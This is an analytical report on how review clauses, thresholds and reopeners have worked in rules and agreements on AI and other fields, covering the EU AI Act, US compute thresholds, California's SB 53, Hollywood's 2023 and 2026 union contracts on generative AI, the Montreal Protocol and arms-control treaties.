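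The regulation also added a ban that owes something to a review clause. It prohibits AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and in some cases systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. Lawmakers justified the ban by citing the spread of "nudification" apps and their duty to keep the list of prohibited practices under review. The apps were doing so much harm that lawmakers might well have acted without the clause, but the yearly review gave them a ready-made reason to reopen a list that was only two years old.

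### The American lines at 10²⁶

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times as high. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order required the commerce secretary to define the technical conditions and update them regularly as needed, so it had much the same weakness as Article 51.

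On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The first model that Epoch estimates to have passed that threshold, Grok-3, came out the following month. The order covered models still in training, so developers may have had to report Grok-3 or others before it was revoked, but any reports were confidential. The Biden administration used the same figure in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls it issued in its last week, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind those too. A president can set or remove a threshold by executive order without Congress.

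California's SB 53, a statute signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the compute used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small companies that exceed the compute threshold avoid them. The state can fine large developers for violating their own safety frameworks.

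SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether these definitions still fit the technology. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them for them to take effect. This is weaker in one way than the European design, since the Commission can amend its threshold by itself. But the department has to reach a conclusion by a known date, and if the legislature ignores a recommended new figure, it will be clear that the legislature is responsible for the delay.

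### How often planned revisions happen

Regulators in other fields have for decades promised to update their rules. *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveyed American health, safety and environmental regulation for programmes in which regulators committed in advance to re-examine a rule and to gather new evidence for the re-examination. It found 32 programmes that showed some intention to adapt, but only five that had done so.

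That is about one in six. The survey was a first attempt and did not cover AI, and some of the other 27 programmes may have had no good reason to change their rules. But the fields it did cover change much more slowly than AI, so their regulators had more time to keep up.

Reviews of air pollution standards were among the successes, though a court had to enforce the schedule. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air quality standards every five years. The agency revised its standards for airborne particles in 1987 but missed the deadline for the next review. The American Lung Association sued, a judge ordered the agency to finish by a fixed date, and in 1997 the agency issued the first limits on fine particles.

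## Hollywood's union contracts on generative AI

Hollywood's union contracts expire every few years, and the two sides then have to negotiate new ones. The unions therefore don't have to sue for a review, as the American Lung Association did when a review of air quality standards was overdue. Writers and actors first agreed to terms on generative AI in 2023 and renegotiated them in 2026. Because the terms are public and the unions can take breaches to arbitration, outsiders can follow how a full cycle of signing, review and renewal affected the terms.

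The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which consists of a western and an eastern union, represents film and television writers. SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors and other performers. Both bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the major studios, streaming services and production companies. In 2023 the writers went on strike for 148 days and the actors for 118, according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA, studios reach tentative deal* (2026). AI was one of the main disputes. The studios have always been reluctant to write rules for a technology before its uses are established, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, and that reluctance helped bring the 2023 talks to an impasse.

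Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026) reports that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA and leads its negotiations, has called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. He has a point about speed, since the writers had binding terms ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the EU's AI Act came into force almost a year later.

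### The writers' meetings, 2023 to 2026

Under the 2023 contract, a studio couldn't force a writer to use AI, and it had to disclose when material it gave a writer was AI-generated. It also couldn't pay the lower fee for a rewrite on the grounds that AI had produced the first draft.

The studios and the guild recorded that the law on generative AI was uncertain and changing quickly. Studios own the copyright in most of the scripts they commission, so they might license those scripts to AI companies as training data. The contract neither allowed nor banned this, which left the hardest question open. DLA Piper (2023) noted that the guild kept the ability to challenge such licensing.

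The contract's review clause required each studio to meet with the guild at least twice a year, at the guild's request and under confidentiality agreements, to discuss how the studio was using AI and planned to use it. Neither side had to change anything afterwards.

Written By, the guild's magazine, reported in 2025 that the guild had met individually with every major studio and had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate scripts or assigning writers to work on AI-generated material. This is reassuring, although much of the information came from the studios themselves.

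The meetings don't seem to have changed any of the contract's terms. The contract allows amendments through a Contract Adjustment Committee, but there is no sign that the parties used it for AI before the 2026 renewal. If the guild had found nothing alarming, it had little reason to ask for changes. On training, it mostly objected to AI companies using scripts without a licence, and on that issue it could only urge the studios, as copyright owners, to "come off the sidelines".

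### Notice of a training licence

The writers' next contract took three weeks to negotiate and runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. It keeps the 2023 protections and the twice-yearly meetings, and it adds a trigger for training licences. Under the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026), a studio must give the guild written notice if it grants a licence that meets all of these conditions:

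- the licensee is not affiliated with the studio;
- the licence provides for payment to the studio;
- it covers writing that falls under the union contract;
- the licensee will use the writing to train a commercially available, public-facing AI system that creates new material.

The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any". Some accounts make this sound stronger than it is. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* describes the meeting as a chance to negotiate compensation. But the studio only has to "meet to discuss" the licence. Elsewhere in the same memorandum, where the parties deal with renewing the whole contract, they promise to continue negotiations "diligently and in good faith". The drafters knew how to write a duty to bargain and didn't write one here. (They did preserve whatever rights the guild has under federal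 labour law, which might give it a separate argument.)

The conditions don't require a studio to tell the guild when it trains its own model on its script library, or when it licenses scripts to a sister company or to a vendor building a private tool.

Timing is another weakness. The Writers Guild of America's summary describes the new duties as applying "should the companies seek to license" scripts, which suggests a warning before the deal. The memorandum, which overrides the summary, requires notice if the studio *grants* a licence, and it sets no deadline. The studio may therefore have signed a deal at a price that leaves no money for writers before the guild hears about it.

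The writers wanted a fixed payment and didn't get one. People with knowledge of the talks told TheWrap that the AMPTP wouldn't set any rate because no studio was about to launch such a licence. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had also recently ended when OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, and this contributed to the refusal. The studios had argued in 2023 too that they shouldn't have to price something that isn't happening. But the best time to set a rate is arguably before anyone has signed a licence, since no studio yet has a particular deal to protect.

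The guild had a more urgent problem than AI. Its health fund had lost $122 million in two years, and the studios offered a record $280 million in new contributions. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* concludes that the writers seem to have traded AI enforcement for the health money. That is hard to prove, but the fund's losses did put pressure on the guild. When a whole contract expires, every subject is open to negotiation at once, and a union may accept weaker AI terms to protect something its members need this year.

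### Synthetic performers

The actors' 2023 contract already contained an AI trigger. A producer that wanted to use a *synthetic performer* had to notify the union and bargain over it. The 2026 contract calls these characters "synthetics". The best known is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the tests a character must meet to count as a synthetic. Generative AI creates it, no human has been hired for the role, it gives the clear impression of being a human performer, no real performer is recognisable in it, and no human provides its voice.

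A *digital replica*, by contrast, is a copy of a particular performer, who generally has rights to consent and payment.

In the 2026 talks, SAG-AFTRA was expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax". A producer using a synthetic performer would have paid the union as much as a human actor would have earned in the role, and so would have saved nothing on wages. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was unacceptable because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them.

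Producers instead agreed that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. They have to show that value over both a live actor and a digital replica. They also accepted a strict timetable for notice and bargaining, which Crabtree-Ireland expects to take about a month per case.

The parties didn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland suggested that producers might cite, for example, a stunt too dangerous or physically impossible for a person, or a character who is artificial in the story. For the stunt, the union would ask why a replica of a real actor couldn't do it.

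The comparison with replicas is a clever part of the clause because it could remain useful as the technology improves, while a fixed threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP goes out of date. Synthetics and replicas rely on much the same technology, so when one gets better the other probably does too, and the gap between them stays small. However, the exact meaning of the test is unclear.

If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what a human would have earned. TheWrap describes arbitration as the next step whenever the two sides fail to agree, while the agents' summary ties it to a violation. Under the summary's account, a producer could give notice, bargain for a month without reaching agreement, and go ahead. The union would then have to persuade an arbitrator that the synthetic didn't add enough value. In both accounts, the arbitrator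 has the final say over the producer's initial judgement.

Whether this deters producers as much as the Tilly Tax would have depends on how often the union wins in arbitration and how large the awards are. For a role that would pay a human $100,000, the tax would have cost the producer $100,000 every time. If the union wins one arbitration in four, the average award has to reach $400,000 to cost producers the same, leaving aside legal fees and the lost month.

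The 2023 contract's expiry date also led the parties to fix some of its terms in the renewal, whereas the writers' meetings had not changed the text of their contract. Producers can now build a replica of an actor from a film's footage, without a scan, and the new contract makes clear that the usual protections apply to such replicas. The 2023 contract let producers use a replica to dub a performance into another language without the actor's consent. The 2026 contract requires consent for productions that start filming from July 2027.

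### A right to bargain without a right to strike

Since the 1940s, Hollywood contracts had usually lasted three years, but the studios wanted four. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed to the extra year only after the employers made it worthwhile. The actors' contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, and RedShark News reports that the union can't call a strike over AI before then. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, AI time horizons would grow about 10,000-fold over those four years.

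The table lists what the unions can do in the meantime. The last row is not about AI, but its default outcome is unusually explicit.

| Union | What starts the process | What the studio must do | If the two sides don't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | The guild asks for a meeting, up to twice a year or more often if the studio agrees | Discuss its use of AI and its plans | Nothing changes |
| Writers and actors | A studio grants a paid licence to an outside AI company for training | Give notice, and discuss the licence if asked | The licence stands |
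| Actors | A producer wants a synthetic in a human role | Give notice, bargain, and show significant additional value | The union may seek damages in arbitration |
| Actors | A studio makes vertical "micro-dramas" on more than an experimental basis | The union may ask the AMPTP to discuss terms | The union may publish recommended terms for actors negotiating alone |

Suppose a studio licenses its films to an AI company in 2027 for $50 million, and SAG-AFTRA asks for a tenth of that for the actors. If the studio refuses, the union can complain publicly and save the demand for 2030, but it can't stop work in the meantime, and the studio keeps earning money from the licence. In 2030 the union will have the same right to discuss the licence, but it could then back its demand with the threat of a strike like those of 2023, which cost the studios billions of dollars.

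The default outcome matters more than how many meetings a contract requires. The synthetics clause is the strongest of the four because a producer who refuses to compromise risks an award of damages. Under the licence clause, a studio that gives notice and turns up risks almost nothing.

Either side can give notice to reopen the writers' contract as a whole only between 90 and 60 days before it expires, which is from 31 January to 2 March 2030. Talks must start within 30 days of the notice, and the old terms stay in full force until the contract expires.

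The actors' contract protects some of their leverage in their next strike. Producers can't use a digital replica in place of a performer who could refuse to work during the strike, if that use requires consent. The agents' summary lists no similar ban on synthetic performers, which may be more useful substitutes than replicas by 2030.

### The critics and the first months

RedShark News reports that some SAG-AFTRA members think the value test is too vague to hold up and expect the studios to test its limits. They also object to a four-year term when AI is changing so quickly. The contract passed with 91.4% of the vote, but only 19.3% of eligible members voted, so the result is weak evidence of how widely members share these doubts.

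Crabtree-Ireland answers that vagueness works in the union's favour, because a studio can't know how an arbitrator will rule and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". In AFP's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), he conceded that the clause falls short of a complete ban, but called it "a very strong disincentive". Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that case-by-case talks also let the two sides work out rules on real projects, and that they could make those rules more concrete in the next contract.

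The union's argument holds for the first few cases. A studio planning an expensive film has little reason to risk a month's delay and an unknown award to save one actor's fee. The argument gets weaker if synthetic performers become cheap enough to fill dozens of roles in a series, because the savings grow with each role while the delay may not. The uncertainty also shrinks once an arbitrator has accepted one producer's idea of significant value, because other producers can copy it. The critics are right about the four-year term, since the union would have to live with a bad ruling until 2030.

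The first synthetic in a human role should be enough to trigger the union's rights to notice and bargaining. The agents' summary ties both to a producer's wish to use a synthetic at all, and Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes the contract the same way. RedShark News, however, describes the bargaining rights as starting once the use of synthetics "begins to scale". That would be a serious gap, because someone would have to decide how much use was enough.

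As of early December 2026, no public report had emerged of a studio giving notice of a training licence or a synthetic performer, or of either union taking one to arbitration. The actors' contract was only five months old. Studio sources had called synthetic performers hypothetical in the spring, and no training licence was imminent, so the triggers are probably untested rather than ignored. It is hard to be sure because the confidentiality terms could allow a studio and a union to discuss a licence privately.

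The Writers Guild of America East has also looked for protection outside the contract. Phillips, in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*, reports that since October the union has offered members free software that scrambles a script so that most AI models can't read it but people can. This may help a writer who sends a draft to an agent or producer, but it won't do much to stop a studio that owns the script from licensing a clean copy.

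## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires governments to assess its limits only once every four years. Yet they have changed those limits at seven meetings since 1990, mostly to make them stricter, according to the list in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. By contrast, the Hollywood writers met the studios twice a year, but those meetings changed nothing in their contract before it came up for renewal. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, which reports on environmental talks, notes that many people regard the protocol as "the most effective environmental treaty in history".

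### A convention without limits

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, could destroy the high-altitude ozone that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which contains no numerical limits. *Article 2* (Ozone Secretariat edition) requires parties to cooperate on research and observation, and to control activities "should it be found" that these are likely to harm people or the environment by changing the ozone layer.

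The article sets a trigger without giving anyone the power to decide whether it has been met. But the convention also committed the parties to work together on later protocols, which set the limits.

Two months after governments adopted the convention, British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. The protocol's original Article 2 froze each country's CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989. The limit would fall to 80% of that level in July 1993 and to 50% in July 1998.

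Unusually, the deeper 50% cut in CFCs would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of CFC consumption, decided otherwise. A country that opposed the cut therefore gained nothing by stalling, because blocking the cut required that majority.

### Adjustments and amendments

The review clause is *Article 6*. It requires the parties to assess the limits on the basis of scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, starting in 1990. A full cycle works like this:

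1. At least a year before an assessment, the parties convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they must examine.
2. The panels report within a year.
3. The secretariat circulates any proposal for new limits at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
4. The parties try to reach consensus, and vote if they can't.
5. New limits normally take effect six months after the parties receive official notice of the decision.

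The protocol has three panels, covering atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The parties endorsed them in 1989, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The terms of reference for the first scientific panel called for internationally recognised atmospheric scientists. A working group of governments then combined the panels' reports and drafted the recommendations, so governments rather than the experts made the decisions. The panels are permanent, so the parties can also send them questions between assessments.

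Parties can use an *adjustment* to tighten limits on a chemical the Protocol already covers, but adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which follows Article 9 of the Vienna Convention and is much slower.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Changes the limits or dates for a listed substance | Adds a substance or changes other rules |
| Notice before the meeting | Six months | Six months |
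| Vote if consensus fails | Two-thirds of parties voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest | Two-thirds of parties voting |
| Ratification | None | Every country decides for itself |
| Takes effect | Normally six months after official notice | 90 days after two-thirds of the parties ratify, unless the amendment sets another number |
| Who is bound | Every party already bound by limits on that substance | Only parties that ratify |

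Under the original 1987 rule for voting on adjustments, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the biggest users most of the power. The London Amendment, *Annex II* (1990), replaced that test with the two separate majorities in the table. After that, the other parties could not outvote developing countries as a group, even though developing countries used few CFCs.

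It is remarkable that governments accept adjustments, which can bind a country to a stricter limit it voted against. The European Commission can also change the AI Act's compute threshold without ratification, but nothing like the Protocol's four-yearly assessment requires it to consider doing so.

### From a halving to a ban in five years

The parties first used the procedure in London in June 1990, and *Annex I* (1990) records the result. They replaced the plan to halve CFC consumption with a plan to end it by 2000. They also agreed to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it, whereas most review clauses leave open whether terms should become stricter or looser.

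At Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the ban forward to 1996, except for uses they agreed were essential (*Annex I*, 1992). The table shows developed countries' limits under each version, as a share of 1986 consumption.

| Year | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 80% from July | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
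| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1998 | 50% from July | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

London replaced the small cut due in 1993 with much larger cuts later. Over the eight years from 1993 to 2000, the original schedule would have let a country use a total of nearly six times its 1986 consumption. London reduced that to about three and a half times, and Copenhagen to one and a half. Developing countries with low consumption could follow ten years behind the London schedule, so their ban came in 2010.

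The London adjustments took effect sooner than the amendment adopted at the same meeting because they did not need ratification. The UK government's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991) gives their effective date as 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting. The amendment did not take effect until August 1992.

The Copenhagen timetable was even tighter. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments agreed there took effect in September 1993, just over three months before the 75% cut in CFCs was due. The amendment from the same meeting needed ratification and didn't come into force until 14 June 1994 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Entry into force of the amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 1994). If the CFC cut had needed ratification too, it would probably have started late.

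An adjustment can also loosen a limit. In 2018 the parties added exemptions to the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs and do less damage to ozone. The exemptions cover uses the parties agree are essential and the servicing of some existing fire-protection equipment.

### Kigali and the slow route

Amendments have been harder to make. In 1990 the parties asked in *Decision II/16* for a review of Article 9 to speed up the amendment procedure, but *Decision III/3* found that there was "no need".

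The drawback of limiting adjustments to substances already on the treaty's list became clearer with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers adopted to replace CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, fast enough to double every five to seven years. The parties couldn't use an adjustment to control them because they weren't listed.

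The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that delegates negotiated for seven years before agreeing in Kigali in October 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the protocol. To avoid a long wait for ratification, they required only 20 parties to ratify the amendment, rather than two-thirds, and it came into force in January 2019. Developed countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group must cut them by 85% by 2047.

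Ten years after the deal, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22, including Algeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have no HFC limits under the treaty. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, so the amendment seems to be working, 14 years after the talks began. The parties should be able to move faster now that HFCs are on the list, because a vote is enough to tighten the schedule.

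### Emissions nobody reported

The treaty relies on countries to report their own production, and this self-reporting can fail badly. In May 2018, scientists led by a team at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, even though countries had been reporting almost no production since 2006.

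A study published the following year used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. Once the emissions were exposed, China tightened enforcement and they soon fell back. But exposure took about six years, and scientists could locate the source only because it happened to be upwind of existing stations. A factory in a region with no stations might have gone unidentified for much longer.

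The parties have not closed that gap. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, they discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South. They couldn't agree on arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. They also considered HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, because atmospheric measurements don't match the emissions countries report. They encouraged governments to share data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

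Part of the trouble is how the treaty defines production. Article 1 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) excludes chemicals that a factory uses up entirely in making other chemicals. The panel's 2022 assessment found that HFCs, HCFCs and some CFCs used this way were escaping in larger amounts than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

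### Why the parties kept tightening

The procedure made it easy to tighten controls, but governments still had to want to. Several conditions helped, and the most important was probably that substitutes existed. People could still have refrigerators because manufacturers could use other chemicals in them. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in March 1988 that it would stop. An early ban on the old product can help a company that has already invested in a replacement.

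The parties probably tightened the limits largely because substitutes had made doing so cheap, and they might have found a way to do it under any treaty. This is the best argument against giving the review clause much credit. But the Copenhagen dates show that the procedure at least determined how soon countries were bound, and the panels on technology and economics gave governments a common source on which uses could already switch to substitutes.

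The treaty discouraged countries from staying out by restricting their trade. Parties had to ban CFC imports from outsiders from January 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. An outsider without its own factories would lose its supply, and one with factories would lose most of its customers. Under the London Amendment, a country that joined the treaty but rejected a later amendment is treated as an outsider for the substances it hasn't accepted. For HFCs, these trade bans don't start until 2033, which may be one reason 22 parties have been able to wait.

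Developing countries got money as well as time to comply, through the Multilateral Fund created by the London Amendment. The Fund pays the agreed extra costs of complying, and its budget for 2027–2029 is $695 million, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years. A clause that works much like a reopener ties the duty to comply to this support. A developing country can notify the secretariat that it can't meet its obligations because it hasn't received the money or technology. The parties must then consider the matter at their next meeting, and nobody can bring non-compliance proceedings against that country until they do. This gives rich countries that want the limits to hold a strong reason to keep paying.

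Finally, scientists could use instruments to measure the ozone overhead and the CFCs in the air, without relying on what governments reported. The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and the United Nations (2018) expects the ozone layer to recover by around mid-century.

### The ozone treaties as a model for AI

Finke sees the Vienna Convention as a precedent for states that don't yet know enough to settle detailed terms. Its signatories were too uncertain to adopt specific measures, so they committed to finding out which ones were appropriate. Finke applies that idea to a treaty limiting AI, whose parties would agree later on the conditions for relaxing the limits.

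Finke's main reservation is that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. Finke therefore wants restrictions, which the convention lacked, to be in force from the start while the parties work out the rest.

Thirty months passed between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. At their current pace, METR's time horizons would grow about 300-fold in that time. Even the London adjustments took more than 14 months from the deadline for proposals to the day they took effect, long enough for about 16-fold growth. An AI treaty could shorten the notice periods, but speeding up the expert assessments that come before a vote would be harder.

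AI also lacks a good equivalent of the substitutes that replaced CFCs. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, but a limit on AI capability withholds what customers want to buy.

The adjustment procedure looks easier to transfer to an AI treaty, because Finke assumes a cap on training compute that the parties raise in steps, and a numerical limit suits a vote without ratification. But the ozone parties voted mostly to tighten their limits, while the parties to this kind of AI treaty would vote to relax theirs. The rule that stopped a reluctant minority from holding up the CFC ban would let a majority raise the AI cap over the objections of the states most worried about the risk.

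## Weapons treaties and the Iran nuclear deal

Weapons treaties rarely let a majority tighten the rules for everyone, as the Montreal Protocol does, but most treaties provide for change in some form. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Her *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016) reports that 96% of them contain some kind of flexibility.

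### How common the clauses are

The figures below come from Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) and from its chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016).

| Feature | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| Limited duration | Most of the sample: over 80% of economic agreements, just over half of environmental ones |
| Withdrawal clause | 70% |
| Escape clause, which lets a state suspend some duties for a time without leaving | 19% |
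| None of the three | About 6% (13 agreements) |

According to Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), states are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they are risk-averse and unsure how the benefits will turn out, and less likely to when limiting it is costly. Koremenos's working paper *The Continent of International Law* (2009) found this kind of uncertainty in 80% of economic agreements, 68% of security agreements and 43% of human rights agreements in an earlier sample of 145 agreements.

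A short term can make a deal possible, as it did for coffee exporters. In 1962 Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers expected to grow. A permanent split of quotas would have been very hard to agree on, so the states accepted one for a few years and renegotiated it in 1968, 1976 and 1983. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over that time. By the same logic, an agreement about AI capabilities is a strong candidate for a fixed term.

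In a sample of 142 treaties, more than half of those on security had no exit clause, while human rights treaties almost always had one, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. States do use exit clauses. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of the 5,416 treaties in the data.

Koremenos's percentages describe what treaties contain, so a clause counts the same whether it works well or nobody ever uses it. The history of particular treaties is a better guide to whether these clauses are used and how well they work.

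### Biological weapons: a review that needs everyone's consent

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a review clause that looks well suited to a fast-moving science. Its parties hold a review conference about every five years, and Article XII requires the review to take new scientific and technological developments into account.

The ban doesn't go out of date easily. It covers biological agents and toxins of any origin, in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a microbe designed next year is already covered. Review conferences have repeatedly confirmed this. But the convention has no way to check whether anyone is cheating. That gap mattered because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

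In 1994 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to negotiate a verification protocol. By 2001 the group had a draft of about 210 pages, under which states would declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the measures wouldn't catch a country determined to cheat and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

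This argument had some merit, since a small laboratory can switch between vaccines and weapons far more easily than a missile base can be disguised. But the group worked by consensus, so one government's refusal ended the negotiation. On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The other parties wouldn't agree, and the conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed in 2002, the parties settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects.

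Since then, governments have spent years discussing a more modest idea, a standing body to review scientific developments between conferences. The 2022 review conference created a working group to recommend measures, including such a body. Governments disagreed over whether a small panel of experts or an open meeting of all parties should conduct the reviews. They came close to a package deal in December 2024, failed to reach consensus, and kept negotiating through 2025. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

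AI companies that worried about biological misuse in 2025 could add safeguards on their own. Under the convention, governments cannot make a similar change until their next meeting, and any one of them can block it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives up its expiry date

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. During the negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but the non-nuclear states resisted. Koremenos describes the bargaining over duration as long and hard in *(Re)discovering the continent*.

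The superpowers gave way on the duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article X, the parties would meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This gave the non-nuclear states leverage, because the nuclear powers would have to ask them for a renewal.

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in 1995 to decide how long to extend it. Indonesia and some others favoured renewing it for fixed periods, which would have preserved the leverage of states without nuclear weapons over those that had them. But more than 100 states, a majority, had already backed a proposal for indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote.

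The non-nuclear states got promises in return, including a treaty by 1996 banning nuclear tests, a stronger review process and an effort to create a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East zone has not been created.

The table shows what the review conferences have produced.

| Conference | Agreed final document? | Main outcome or obstacle |
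|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | A declaration reviewing the treaty |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament and a test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | A declaration reviewing the treaty |
| 1990 | No | A test ban |
| 1995 | In part | Indefinite extension and related decisions, but no agreed review of the treaty |
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Long disputes over the agenda |
| 2010 | Yes | A 64-point action plan |
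| 2015 | No | The Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran's nuclear programme |

The parties agreed on a final document at two of the four conferences before 1995 and at two of the six since. That fits the idea that the expiry date gave the nuclear powers a reason to compromise, but the sample is tiny, and relations between the great powers have also got much worse since 2010.

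At the 2026 conference, the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, put forward four versions of a final document, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The last version was modest, but the parties still did not agree on it. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran that the United States insisted on including. Viet then asked for a purely procedural agreement to strengthen the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

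Arms Control Today reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) is a little less bleak, finding that rhetorical support for the treaty remains strong but follow-through has been weak. Deadlock over one subject can also hide other disagreements. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), Elbahtimy recalls that the public clashes in 2015 and 2022 hid wide disappointment with drafts that many governments thought too weak.

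The conference's rules allow a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, but the parties have never used one to adopt a final document. This is understandable, because states that own the weapons wouldn't disarm under a plan passed over their objections.

The parties did not necessarily choose badly in 1995. If they had extended the treaty for a single period of 25 years, it would have come up for renewal in 2020. A failed review conference is embarrassing, but a failed renewal could have released almost every country in the world from its promise not to build nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear states would have suffered from that too, so their threat to let the treaty lapse was never entirely credible. Repeated renewals by majority vote would have preserved some of their leverage but put the whole treaty at risk each time.

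### Chemical weapons: 27 months to change a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the same kind of broad ban as the biological treaty, but it also has inspectors and schedules, which list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers nerve agents and other substances with little or no peaceful use. The parties did not change the schedules for more than two decades.

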